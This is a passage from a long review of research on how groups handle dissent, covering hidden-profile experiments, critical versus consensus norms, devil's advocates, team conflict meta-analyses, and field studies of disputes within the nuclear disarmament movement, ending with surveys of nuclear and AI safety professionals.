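A group can also fail when everyone is honest, friendly and free to speak. In a group decision task called a hidden profile, no member can identify the correct choice from what she knows before the discussion. *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (2011) explains that the facts everyone shares point to the wrong choice, so members can find the right one only by pooling the facts that each alone knows.

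*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, while B has three good points and six bad ones, so A is better. The experimenter tells all the judges A's three bad points and B's three good ones, then tells each judge two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones that the others don't hear. Each judge therefore knows two good and three bad points about A, and three good and two bad points about B. All three prefer B, and will choose B unanimously if they only compare preferences.

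Most groups fail at hidden-profile tasks, in which the relevant facts are divided among the members. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision on these tasks than when every member had all the facts. An earlier meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, described by Jarrett (2009) in *How to improve group decision making*, found that groups did better on problems that had a correct answer than on those where they sought a consensus.

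The failure arises partly because a fact is more likely to be mentioned when more people know it. Suppose each of three judges has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one judge knows comes up 40 percent of the time. A fact that all three know comes up about 78 percent of the time, because the chance that all three omit it is only about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The gap grows with the size of the group. People also tend to repeat shared facts more often and to give more weight to evidence that fits their initial preference.

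This adds a third explanation for a quiet meeting, besides agreement and fear. A member may not mention a decisive fact because the discussion never turns to it, or because she does not realise that nobody else knows it, and protecting critics from punishment would not help in either case.

Disagreement might help, because people who prefer different candidates have a reason to explain themselves. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who devised the task in 1985, looked for this benefit and did not find it. In later studies, however, groups whose members arrived with different preferences found the right answer more often, even if nobody had preferred it at the start. Training has been less successful. One pair of exercises got groups to discuss more of their information and favour their initial preferences less, but did not improve their decisions. Hearing a new fact may not be enough to change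 a group's mind if the group gives it too little weight.

The hidden-profile task exaggerates the danger of consensus because the experimenter deliberately makes the shared facts misleading. In ordinary life, what everyone knows is often right. The experiments show that groups are bad at correcting a misleading common picture, but they don't measure how often real groups have one.

### A norm of consensus or a norm of criticism

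*Quality of decision making and group norms* (2001), by Tom Postmes, Russell Spears and Sezgin Cihangir, reports two experiments that tested whether a group's norms affect its judgement. Groups in the consensus condition first made a poster together, while those in the critical condition debated a policy proposal. Members picked up the norm from how their group behaved during this first task, so nobody had to state it. Each group then had to make a decision for which the important facts were unevenly distributed among its members.

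The critical norm improved decisions in both experiments, and the consensus norm did not. Groups with a consensus norm valued shared information more highly than critical groups did, and the value members placed on information predicted their decisions well. In the second experiment, the same treatment did not change the decisions of people working alone. This suggests that the critical norm changed how members used one another's information, rather than simply making each member think more carefully.

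These experiments are good evidence that the outcome depends on norms and organisation. The researchers specified the norms in advance, as a fair test requires. But two experiments by one team cannot show how long such a norm lasts. A group that has just argued about a proposal may still be inclined to argue an hour later, but could lose the habit within a month if its leader disliked argument.

### Why people go along with a group

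People may conform for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another. In Solomon Asch's experiments, several actors claimed that two lines of obviously different lengths matched, and many participants agreed with them at least once. Psychologists have traditionally distinguished normative influence, in which a person says what others want to hear to gain their approval or avoid their disapproval, from informational influence, in which she changes her mind because she thinks others have given her a good reason.

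Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, argues that this division leaves out much of what happens in groups. Members often trust their group to know things they do not, especially when they are uncertain and see the other members as similar to themselves. They can then accept its view sincerely, without pressure. When researchers repeated Asch's experiment, participants conformed more if the actors belonged to their own group. Spears also reports that people who identify strongly with a group are more likely to follow its norms.

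McCauley concluded that in two of Janis's cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, members had complied outwardly without being persuaded, but that in the other four groupthink cases they had accepted the group's view. Anonymous comments or a promise not to punish critics might have helped the advisers who disagreed in private. These measures would have done little for those who sincerely agreed, who needed new evidence or somebody from outside the group. The same applies to deference in AI safety, where a newcomer may defer to a respected researcher without feeling any pressure to do so.

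### Who objects

Dominic Packer's normative conflict model (2008) explains why people who identify strongly with a group can be more willing to criticize it than weak identifiers, even though they usually follow its norms more closely. Packer separates dissent, in which a member challenges a norm to change it, from disengagement, in which she distances herself from the group. Dissent takes effort and can have bad consequences for the dissenter, so a member needs a reason to attempt it. A strong identifier who comes to think that a norm is harming the group has a reason, because she is attached to the group. A weak identifier who notices the same harm may not think dissent is worth the trouble, and may keep quiet or leave.

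Packer and Chasteen tested the model in four studies in *Loyal Deviance* (2010). In the first, people recalled times when they had disagreed with their groups, and strong identifiers said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In two later experiments, participants thought about the harm a norm might do. Strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals. A 2009 paper by Packer, listed by the Group Processes Lab, gives a related finding in its title: "weakly identified members remain silent, strongly identified members dissent about collective problems".

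These results contradict a simple version of the claim that cohesion suppresses criticism. They also limit the opposite claim, that cohesion encourages criticism, because attachment leads to dissent only when a member already believes that the group is harming itself. In a movement whose members learn from one another which plans are harmful, the most devoted people might never come to believe this. The experiments also mostly measured willingness to object, which is easier than actually objecting. Workplace studies, which look at what employees do, have been less consistent. Several found no link, or a negative one, between employees' identification with an organisation and their readiness to break its rules for its own good.

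If Packer's model is right, members who see a problem are more likely to leave when they are weakly attached to the group (Hirschman's "exit") and more likely to speak up when they are strongly attached ("voice"). An organisation's most loyal members may therefore also be its most persistent critics.

### Who gets a hearing

In *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"* (2002), Matthew Hornsey, Tina Oppes and Alicia Svensson had Australians read critical remarks about Australians. Participants took the same remarks better from an Australian than from a foreigner. Praise did not produce this difference.

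Hornsey and Armin Imani found in 2004 that Australians took criticism of their country better from fellow Australians because they were more inclined to think that those critics meant to be constructive. Knowledge of the country did not explain the difference, since foreigners who had lived in Australia were no better received than foreigners who had not. An outsider therefore cannot easily gain an insider's advantage by learning more about the group, and a well-informed critic of AI safety from another field may get a worse hearing than a less informed insider. However, the participants were judging strangers' comments about a nation of millions. They did not have to change a plan they had spent years on or keep working with the critic afterwards.

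Who counts as an insider can change. Spears describes an experiment by Barbara David and John Turner in which radical feminists influenced moderate feminists when the researchers described both as part of the same feminist movement, but not when they described the radicals as a separate group. The experiment concerned persuasion inside a movement, while the radical flank effect concerns outside support for a movement's moderates. By the same reasoning, Reichstadter might have had a better chance of persuading Anthropic's employees if they had seen him as another person afraid of AI rather than as a protester against their company.

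Members may be especially harsh towards a critic who seems to side with opponents. *Social Identity and Dissent* reports an economist's experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis. Participants punished deviations from their own side's norms more when the deviation agreed with the other side, and those who identified strongly with their side did so most. Strong identifiers were also more willing to deviate themselves when doing so opposed the other side's norms. So the same people may tolerate a colleague who thinks the group is too moderate and punish one who thinks the other side has a point. Such a group could have plenty of internal criticism, all of it urging the group further from its opponents.

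Timing may also matter. Research on norms suggests that groups penalise dissenters more as consensus grows. *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* instead predicts a curved relationship between consensus and the penalty for dissent in decision-making groups, because members might value agreement at one stage and an objection at another. An activist who raises a concern on the day of a march may therefore get a different reception from one who raises it at the first planning meeting.

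*Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a manuscript on principled dissidents, says that no earlier work has directly compared how dissenters see themselves with how others see them. The comparison would be useful because Packer's dissenters think of themselves as loyal, while Hornsey's results suggest that others' reactions to dissent depend on whether they agree with it.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

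A group could appoint a critic rather than rely on someone being brave enough to speak up. Janis recommended appointing a member as devil's advocate, to argue against the favoured plan whether or not she believes her arguments. This seems safer for everyone, because the critic does not risk her reputation and colleagues need not take her objections personally.

Dissent is safer when it is an assigned role, but Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that it is also less useful to the group. In a 2001 experiment, groups discussed compensation in a personal injury case, and one member argued for an unpopular position. In some groups she sincerely held that position, and in others the members knew she was playing a role. Groups produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to hold the view she was assigned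 to defend. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

One explanation is that colleagues have little reason to engage with someone assigned to dissent, because they cannot change her mind and know she will stop when the exercise ends. A sincere dissenter will keep disagreeing unless someone answers her. Her persistence also makes her more annoying, but the groups in the experiment did not have to work with her afterward.

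An appointed critic may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's recommendation alone. A group cannot create a sincere dissenter by assigning the role, but it can look for someone who already disagrees and ask her to speak.

### Disagreement about the work and about people

Researchers who study teams distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the content of the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction and dislike. Many expected task conflict to help teams by exposing mistakes, and relationship conflict to hurt them.

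In a 2003 meta-analysis, Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart were surprised to find that teams with more task conflict performed worse. The average correlation was −0.23, almost the same as the −0.22 for relationship conflict. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, so task conflict accounted for about 5 percent of the differences in performance. Task conflict was less negatively correlated with performance in studies where it was only weakly correlated with relationship conflict.

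Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn repeated the meta-analysis in 2012 with 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. They confirmed that relationship conflict goes with worse performance (a correlation of −0.16), but found almost no average link for task conflict (−0.01). Task conflict had a more positive link to performance when it was not closely tied to relationship conflict, in top management teams, and when researchers measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance.

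The first condition matters most for people trying to prevent a catastrophe, because their disputes over methods can easily become personal. Friendship might prevent this by helping a critic's colleagues assume good intentions, or it might make the criticism feel like a betrayal. The meta-analyses do not show which happens more often.

Average correlations between disagreement and team performance are weak evidence about causes. Most of the underlying studies asked team members how much they disagreed and compared their answers with some measure of performance. Failure may cause the arguments, and a team that never argues may look successful until someone discovers a mistake that an argument would have exposed. An average correlation near zero therefore does not mean that a particular objection makes no difference.

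### From student groups to catastrophic risk

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students who met for an hour or two and never had to work together again, and some did not meet at all. In *The Presence of Norms in the Absence of Groups* (Cruz, Henningsen and Williams, 2000), 184 undergraduates read a transcript of other people's discussion and then made a decision. This design isolates the effect of what others say, but participants did not risk losing friends by disagreeing.

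The decisions were also small. Participants ranked the items that would help them survive a shipwreck, chose among applicants to a business course, or suggested how a university could recruit students. For the ranking tasks, experimenters could usually compare the answers with those of experts. People who work on nuclear or AI risk have no such answers to check against, so even a group that is excellent at criticism may not know which criticisms to accept.

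The experiments involved only mild threats and weak social ties. Turner's participants feared an embarrassing videotape, and a name label can make strangers feel like a group, but only briefly. An AI safety researcher may share a house, an employer and a source of funding with the people whose plan she doubts. She could lose far more by objecting than any participant did. If so, the laboratory results understate how much closeness keeps people from speaking up. But she has also had years to learn that her friends will forgive her for disagreeing, and an hour-long experiment cannot measure how much this trust helps.

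*Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) studied groups with more at stake, applying the statement-sorting method from the historical cases to the leaders of seven Fortune 500 companies. These executives had careers and money to lose, but the researchers could not randomly assign them to friendly or unfriendly teams, so the study has the same weakness as Janis's cases.

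Even the laboratory findings may be less reliable than their fame suggests. When a large collaboration repeated 100 published psychology experiments in 2015, fewer than half gave statistically significant results again, and social psychology did worse than cognitive psychology. Later projects, in which many laboratories ran the same experiment, were more successful with the few procedures that involved real interaction between people. That is mildly encouraging for the hidden-profile task, which many teams have used and which usually requires people to talk to one another. The experiments on norms and on devil's advocates have been repeated far less often.

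## Field studies of disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement

Sociologists who study movements in the field watch people argue about a cause they have worked on for years, often with friends they will see again the next week. Unlike experimenters, these sociologists cannot rerun a dispute with a different leader or a friendlier group. The nuclear disarmament movement suits this kind of research because its members have argued in public since the 1950s and kept many records.

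Kretschmer distinguishes infighting, which is disagreement among people who share a movement or an organisation, from factionalism, which is competition between organised rivals inside it, and schism, which is a formal break. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, criticise researchers for often treating the three as one. This is misleading, because someone who counts only schisms sees only the arguments that ended in a break and may conclude that arguing itself harms movements.

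### Benford's frame disputes

The central study is Robert Benford's *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993). A frame is an interpretation of what is going on and what matters about it. For example, a disarmament campaigner sees a missile as a threat to life, while its defenders see it as protection from an enemy. Benford used the term "frame disputes" for disagreements among campaigners over such interpretations. He studied activists in Austin, Texas, in the early 1980s by joining in their work, interviewing them and reading their documents. According to Seele's *The resonance of the humanitarian initiative in the United States* (2017), the study covered twelve organisations. Benford's companion article, *You Could Be the 100th Monkey* (1993), drew on four years of fieldwork in the movement to explain how activists persuaded others to take part.

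Some of the disputes were about what causes the danger. *The Role of Ideas*, a teaching text on social movements, describes one among Freeze groups in Austin. Some wanted to focus on underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, while others wanted to focus on the policies and politicians that fuelled it. The choice affects what a group does next, because voters can remove politicians but not an industry.

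Other disputes were about the remedy. Kretschmer describes a sharp one within the national Freeze campaign. Its moderates lobbied politely for gradual cuts in weapons spending, because they thought elected officials would listen to nothing else. Its radicals wanted to change how the country fought and paid for wars. They broke into secure sites, poured their own blood on weapons and beat them with ordinary tools.

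Benford's remaining type of dispute concerns resonance, or what the public will accept. A California ballot measure shows the stakes. Its organisers first called for a nuclear weapons freeze and for the money saved to go to human needs. When polls showed that this version would fail, they rewrote it to cover only weapons, and voters passed it in 1982.

Polls can help settle disputes about resonance, but not about whether the weapons industry causes the arms race or whether a freeze would make war less likely. Activists who mostly argue about their message may therefore become very good at winning support for a plan that none of them has examined. Researchers cannot detect this problem by counting disputes, because an argument about a slogan counts the same as an argument about strategy.

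Benford identified 51 disputes. All but two were between groups from different factions, most often the most moderate and the most radical. If the twelve organisations had been divided evenly into three factions, 18 of the 66 possible pairs would have been within a faction. Had every pair been equally likely to quarrel, about 14 of the 51 disputes would then have been within a faction, rather than two.

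The imbalance fits the view that cohesion suppresses criticism, but it has other possible causes. People who agree tend to join the same group, which leaves them less to argue about. Allies may also settle their differences informally, before an observer would call them a dispute. And if researchers assign groups to factions partly by what the groups argue about, most disputes will fall between factions almost by definition. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask members privately which doubts about their own faction they had never raised.

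Accounts of how the disputes affected the movement vary, even from the same scholar. Kretschmer writes in her 2024 chapter that groups at the radical and moderate extremes suffered most from factionalism and collapsed when they could not resolve their differences. Her earlier review with Ghaziani is closer to Benford's abstract, and quotes his conclusion that infighting was "detrimental and facilitative". Disputes drained some organisations of resources and spurred others to act. They caused some splits, but also drew members together and helped groups divide up the work of explaining the cause to different audiences.

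If a quarrel with another faction draws a group's members closer, it may also make them less willing to admit that the other faction has a point.

### SANE and the exclusion of communists

SANE wanted to stop nuclear tests, and by 1960 it could fill Madison Square Garden in New York. Shortly before a rally there in May, Senator Thomas Dodd, whose subcommittee investigated communist influence, summoned the rally's organiser, Henry Abrams. Abrams refused to say whether he was a communist, and SANE's co-chairman, Norman Cousins, removed him. Dodd then publicly called on SANE to purge communists, and the national board declared them unwelcome as members and required local chapters to apply for new charters.

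SANE's leaders and their critics both wanted a test ban but disagreed about who could help win one. The leaders thought that members who excused Soviet tests would discredit a campaign against all nuclear tests. They also doubted that such members shared the goal, since a loyal communist might want only the American tests to stop. Critics such as the pacifist A. J. Muste thought SANE should have defied the senator. They believed that a peace group that tested its members' loyalty strengthened the suspicion that made peace hard to discuss.

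The critics said this openly and the leaders replied with reasons, but the board did not change its mind. It also imposed penalties. Abrams lost his post, and chapters that would not accept the new terms lost their place in the organisation. Robert Gilmore, a pacifist on the board, resigned in protest. The dispute meets the first condition of productive critique, partly meets the second and fails the other two.

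SANE nevertheless got much of what it wanted. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground, after Cousins had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. We cannot tell from the treaty whether SANE was right to exclude anyone, because many others were also working for it. Women Strike for Peace, which began in 1961, campaigned for it while refusing to screen its members for communist ties, and scientists pursued it through private diplomacy. Supporters of the exclusions could still argue that only a group free of suspected communist ties could have had a messenger like Cousins.

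### The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Committee of 100

In Britain, people who agreed on the goal and the policy still split over whether to break the law. The chairman of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), Canon John Collins, relied on legal marches and persuading the Labour Party, whose conference voted for CND's policy of unilateral disarmament in October 1960. Bertrand Russell, CND's president, had come to think that newspapers ignored orderly protest and that there was little time left. That autumn he resigned as president and helped to found the Committee of 100, whose members would commit mass civil disobedience.

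The two men had little chance to argue the question calmly, because Russell had been planning the committee while he was still president of CND, and the news leaked to the press. Collins feared that illegal protests would alienate the public and the Labour Party just as CND was winning the party over, while Russell feared that respectable methods would succeed too late. Both were predicting how other people would react, and both could have been right about different audiences.

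Both of them could cite events in their favour. In September 1961 the police arrested more than 1,300 people at a sit-down in Trafalgar Square, and Russell, aged 89, spent a week in prison. The newspapers covered this. The Labour conference reversed its vote that October, but the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, had promised to fight the policy from the day it passed, so the sit-downs may have had little to do with the reversal. CND's marches remained very large in 1961 and 1962. Both organisations shrank after the test ban of 1963, and the Committee of 100 closed in 1968.

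Everyone heard the criticism in this dispute, and many people answered it, though often angrily. CND did not adopt civil disobedience at the time, but it did not expel supporters who sat down in the road, and many people belonged to both CND and the committee. The harshest punishment came from the courts, which imprisoned several of the committee's organisers in 1962 after a protest at an American airbase. When CND revived in the early 1980s, it began to support nonviolent direct action.

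Ghaziani and Kretschmer describe a similar case in the American women's movement. Conservative members left the National Organization for Women over its support for abortion rights and formed their own group, which adopted the same position a few years later. People who lose an argument with colleagues may accept the other side's position once they no longer have to concede in front of them, and a researcher who stops observing at the split will miss this change.

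### The Freeze and the single issue

Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, launched the Freeze in 1980 with a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Some established pacifist groups helped her publish it. The proposal was easy to explain and applied equally to both sides. Most of its supporters did not share the pacifists' opposition to war in general.

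The older groups objected that a freeze would leave the causes of war untouched. Advocates of a single issue replied that a campaign that tried to fix everything would divide its supporters and waste its chance to win one thing. Both arguments were serious. The California measure supports the case for a single issue, but only as a way to win votes. The older groups' objection was never tested, because the government never adopted a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, easily won re-election in 1984. The campaign shrank and merged with SANE in 1987.

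Members of the Freeze could criticize its narrow aim without being expelled, and the older groups kept their own platforms. Critics got replies, but their criticism changed little. The national campaign mostly kept to its single issue, while progress stalled and distrust grew between its lobbyists and its radicals.

Mobilization for Survival, a coalition that older peace groups set up in 1977, changed its policy a great deal as local activists joined. Many of these activists cared about nuclear power and radioactive waste as well as war. They became the majority, attracted more press coverage than the founders and got the coalition to oppose everything nuclear. The founders thought the newcomers lacked a coherent plan. Kretschmer attributes much of the policy change to the newcomers' numbers and publicity, so it is weak evidence that anyone answered a criticism on its merits.

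### The rally of 12 June 1982

The June 12 Coalition included dozens of groups that wanted to hold a huge demonstration against the arms race in New York in June 1982, during the United Nations special session on disarmament. They disagreed about what the demonstration should demand. One side wanted a single message about the nuclear freeze. The other called the day a "golden opportunity" to show how nuclear technology threatened every part of society and was connected to other injustices.

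The dispute was partly about resonance and partly about control, since each side wanted credit for leading the movement. Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several member groups, worried that the coalition was taking on too many issues. He thought its members could hold whatever views they liked on Cuba or abortion, but one event could not emphasise them all. Kretschmer agrees that coalitions do best when they concentrate on what their members have in common.

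The quarrel put the event at risk, but by most estimates between 750,000 and a million people gathered in and around Central Park. Two days later, police arrested more than 1,600 protesters who were blocking the entrances to the missions of five nuclear-armed states. Holding the blockade on a separate day let radicals break the law without involving families who had come for a legal march.

The organisers voiced their criticisms loudly and answered them at least in part. They had to settle on a plan because the date was fixed, and rivals who disliked the result still took part. However, most of the people in the park had not attended the planning meetings and may not have known about the dispute. The case shows that a bitter dispute among leaders need not keep the public away, but not that the dispute improved the rally, because nobody can say how many people would have come if the organisers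 had got along.

### Why some groups split

William Gamson compared 53 American protest groups in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) and found that groups that split were more likely to fail. Centralised groups, in which a few leaders had authority over the rest, were the best at avoiding splits. A leader who can make a final decision can end an argument that would otherwise go on until one side left. But Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out that Gamson measured conflict only by formal schism. In his figures, a group that argued well and stayed together therefore looks the same as one whose members were afraid to argue. In 1960, SANE's board used its authority to end the group's dispute by making people leave.

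Gary Downey's study of the Clamshell Alliance (1986) shows the opposite danger. A rule that gives every member a veto protects critics, but it leaves leaders to choose between doing nothing and breaking the rule. The alliance opposed a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, rather than nuclear weapons. It made decisions by consensus, which worked while it was small. After a mass occupation of the site in 1977 made it famous, it had to satisfy both strict pacifists and people willing to cut through fences. In 1978 a group of leaders accepted the state's offer of a legal rally in place of another occupation, without the full consultation that members expected. Many felt betrayed, and the alliance broke up.

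Kretschmer's account of growth helps to reconcile the two findings. A small group whose members know and trust one another can manage with consensus. New members bring different priorities and have no old friendships with the founders, so a larger group may need majority votes or separate committees. On this account, close ties help people disagree without splitting, which fits the idea that a shared cause makes criticism safe. It could also fit the idea that cohesion suppresses criticism, if the founders stay together by avoiding their differences. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the founders said to one another before the newcomers arrived, and few field studies began early enough to record it.

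Growth also makes it easier to leave. When money and recruits are plentiful, a discontented faction can start its own group and expect it to survive, so it has less need to press for change from within. Hirschman calls these two options exit and voice. Kretschmer thinks such splits can be good for a movement, because people who would never join a pacifist fellowship may join a doctors' group or a mothers' group. But the original organisation may fare worse without its critics.

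Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that inclusive groups, which have loose requirements, are less likely to split because members can hold other views and belong to other organisations. Exclusive groups, which insist on strict principles and large commitments of time, tend to produce breakaway factions because members with serious doubts can only suppress them or leave. SANE became more exclusive in 1960. CND, whose supporters could also join the Committee of 100, stayed fairly inclusive and survived its dispute with less damage.

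In 1997, Deborah Balser compared four American organisations, including Students for a Democratic Society and the environmental group Earth First!, and found that governments, funders and other groups often set off their splits. Decentralised groups tolerate dissent well in calm conditions, but the same differences become urgent when an outside threat forces everyone to choose a response. As the authorities became less responsive to Students for a Democratic Society, for example, one wing grew readier to use violence, while another argued that throwing rocks at the police would lose public support.

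SANE fits Balser's explanation well, since its members had lived with their political differences until a senator made an issue of them. Her work also suggests that norms and organisation don't determine everything, since the same rules may produce open debate in a quiet year and expulsions in a frightening one. A group can still prepare by deciding in advance how it will treat a member whom an opponent attacks, whereas SANE's leaders had to decide in the days around a major rally.

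### When radicals help moderates

Radicals in a movement can affect its moderates without persuading them of anything, by changing how much support the moderates receive. This is called the radical flank effect. It may be negative, if the radicals make the whole cause look dangerous, or positive, if they make the moderates look reasonable by comparison. In 1984, Herbert Haines described a positive effect in the American civil rights movement. When Black Power groups gained prominence in the 1960s, powerful people who found them alarming became more supportive of the moderate organisations.

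For *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described in the same way, and another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics such as violence or destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A group with radical demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

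The experiments held the moderate group constant while changing the radicals, which historians cannot do. But participants gave their opinions soon after reading a description, without having sat in a traffic jam behind a protest or heard an opponent say that the two groups were really the same. Neither movement in the experiments was about nuclear weapons, and people can support a moderate organisation without supporting its policy.

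If the effect holds in Britain's case, Collins may have underestimated how much the Committee of 100 was helping him. People who disliked seeing police carry protesters away could have viewed a legal march led by a clergyman more favourably. They could also have judged all the protesters alike, as he feared. Nobody surveyed the public in a way that would distinguish these reactions.

The effect also makes public criticism harder to interpret. In the 1970s, moderate feminists in Texas wanted a conservative legislature to pass a limited bill on women's equality. According to a 2015 study by Holly McCammon, Erin Bergner and Sandra Arch, the moderates deliberately presented themselves and the radicals as enemies, although the division was partly false, and won over legislators who had opposed them. Much of their sharp public criticism was intended for legislators rather than for the radicals.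 The researchers thought the tactic made sense only where politicians were otherwise hostile, and that a united movement would do better with sympathetic ones.

### The ban treaty

The movement's main current dispute is over the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. From 2010, a coalition of governments, Red Cross societies and campaign groups set out to change how diplomats talked about these weapons by saying less about deterrence and more about burns, radiation, failed harvests and destroyed hospitals. In 2016 a committee of the United Nations General Assembly voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to start negotiating a ban. The United States, Britain and most of their allies boycotted the talks. They favoured a step-by-step approach, in which nuclear-armed states would agree on limits, inspections and reductions as conditions allowed.

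Benford's three types describe the argument well. Supporters of the ban think the weapons themselves are the main danger, while many arms controllers put more weight on the rivalries that lead states to want them. Supporters think a ban will make the weapons shameful and so put pressure even on governments that refuse to sign. Sceptics want commitments that nuclear-armed states will accept and inspectors can verify. The two sides also disagree about which public they need to persuade. Seele, in a student thesis written as the talks began, thought the humanitarian message was gaining some ground in Britain but was unlikely to have much influence in the United States.

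This is partly a dispute about goals. Governments that defend the step-by-step approach often say they want a world without nuclear weapons while modernising their own, and campaigners have good reason to doubt them. But some specialists who want fewer nuclear weapons also had doubts about the ban. Early in 2017, Adam Mount and Richard Nephew argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a badly drafted treaty could harm the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. They feared that a state that wanted to escape the older treaty's obligations might leave it and point to its membership of the new one.

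The negotiators addressed part of this worry. The new treaty's preamble calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty the cornerstone of the disarmament and non-proliferation regime, and countries that join the new treaty must keep at least the inspection arrangements they already have. However, they do not have to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some diplomats at the talks were already anxious to protect that treaty, so outside critics may not have prompted the wording. Still, the wording shows that a movement can take up an objection that its opponents also use.

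Critics of the ban could publish freely, and many had better access to nuclear-armed governments than its supporters did. Policy professionals may instead face penalties for supporting the ban, because their careers can depend on that access. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons does list governments that it considers unsupportive, but this puts pressure on states rather than on colleagues who have doubts.

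Neither supporters of the nuclear ban treaty nor arms controllers have much success to show. The ban came into force in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Supporters of the ban can argue that step-by-step arms control is now going backwards, while arms controllers can reply that the ban hasn't removed any warheads. Both would learn something if an ally of the United States joined the ban and stopped relying on nuclear protection, or if the United States and Russia negotiated new limits.

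### What field researchers measure

Researchers can more easily find out whether an organisation survived, or how many people came to a rally, than whether its members argued well. Gamson counted schisms, and the June 12 Coalition is best known for the crowd in Central Park, but neither measure shows whether anyone noticed a mistake in a plan. Turnout also depends on much besides how well members get along. The *Introduction* (2025) to a set of articles on the disarmament movement observes that even recognised dangers often fail to produce mass protest. According to David Meyer, the first wave of broad concern about the bomb lasted only a few years, until people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

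Field researchers also hear from some people more than others. Benford (1997) criticized research on framing, including his own tradition, for describing and naming frames more often than systematically testing claims about them, and for concentrating on leaders. A leader who remembers a frank debate may have chaired a meeting at which a new volunteer did not dare to speak. Groups that manage their conflicts well often do so in private, so the disputes that the public and later researchers learn about are disproportionately the badly managed ones.

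It is also hard to tell whether disputes caused a movement's decline or resulted from it. Diarmuid Maguire found that British activists had disagreed about policy and strategy from the start of their 1980s campaign, but that the disagreements became much more visible after the campaign began to decline. Journalists who arrived late could easily have concluded that the infighting had caused the decline. A shrinking group has less money to share, and its members have more reason to ask who is to blame. A movement can also shrink after a victory, just as its old differences emerge, because people who cared only about the demand that was met leave.

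Studying the same groups more than once gives slightly better evidence. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* reports a survey of American peace organisations in 1988 and again in 1992, as the Cold War ended and the movement shrank. By 1992, they placed less emphasis on ideas like the freeze, which had treated the arms race as a matter between two superpowers. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, so at least some of the groups probably changed their message in response to world events, regardless of who was winning their internal disputes.

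## Interviews and surveys of people who work on nuclear and AI risk

An interviewer can ask people in private about doubts they have never raised with colleagues. Such doubts rarely appear in old minutes or newspapers, and even a sociologist observing meetings may miss them. Since 2019, several teams have asked people who work on nuclear weapons or AI safety about their colleagues, funders and the state of their field. People in nuclear policy complained mostly about superiors, rivals and money, while those in AI safety complained more about hero worship, closeness to the leading AI companies and a lack of contact with outsiders.

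### The studies and their funders

The earliest of these studies is *The “Consensual Straitjacket”* (2019), from the Washington think tank New America. Hurlburt, Weingarten and colleagues interviewed women who had held important posts in American nuclear policy. A few months later, interviewers spoke to nuclear policy professionals in Washington for N Square's *Greater Than* (2019). Five foundations, including Ploughshares Fund, had set up N Square to encourage new ideas about nuclear threats. Ploughshares Fund also surveyed the wider field for *Evolving the Field* (2022). Egeland and Pelopidas, in *No such thing as a free donation*, examined who pays for foreign policy think tanks and asked analysts how the money affects their work.

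On the AI side, Euan McLean conducted the 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*. The company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, and Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. A companion article, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, added a parallel survey of effective altruists.

| Study | Who answered | When | Who paid for or published it |
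|---|---|---|---|
| Hurlburt and colleagues | 23 women with careers in US nuclear policy | Published March 2019 | Ploughshares Fund paid |
| N Square | 72 nuclear policy professionals in Washington | Summer 2019 | Five foundations set up N Square |
| Egeland and Pelopidas | 9 think tank analysts and 4 grant managers | 2020–21 | European Research Council paid |
| Ploughshares Fund | 158 people in nuclear policy, mostly in the US | December 2021 | Ploughshares Fund conducted it |
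| *Big Picture AI Safety* | 17 AI safety specialists | March 2023 – February 2024 | FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, published it |
| Berg and colleagues | About 125 alignment researchers, and about 250 effective altruists in the parallel survey | 2024 | AE Studio conducted it |

Foundations that finance nuclear policy work funded three of the four nuclear studies. People who depend on a foundation may hesitate to criticise it to an interviewer it pays. Yet many informants complained about funders, and the foundations published the complaints, which makes them more credible than if a hostile group had collected them.

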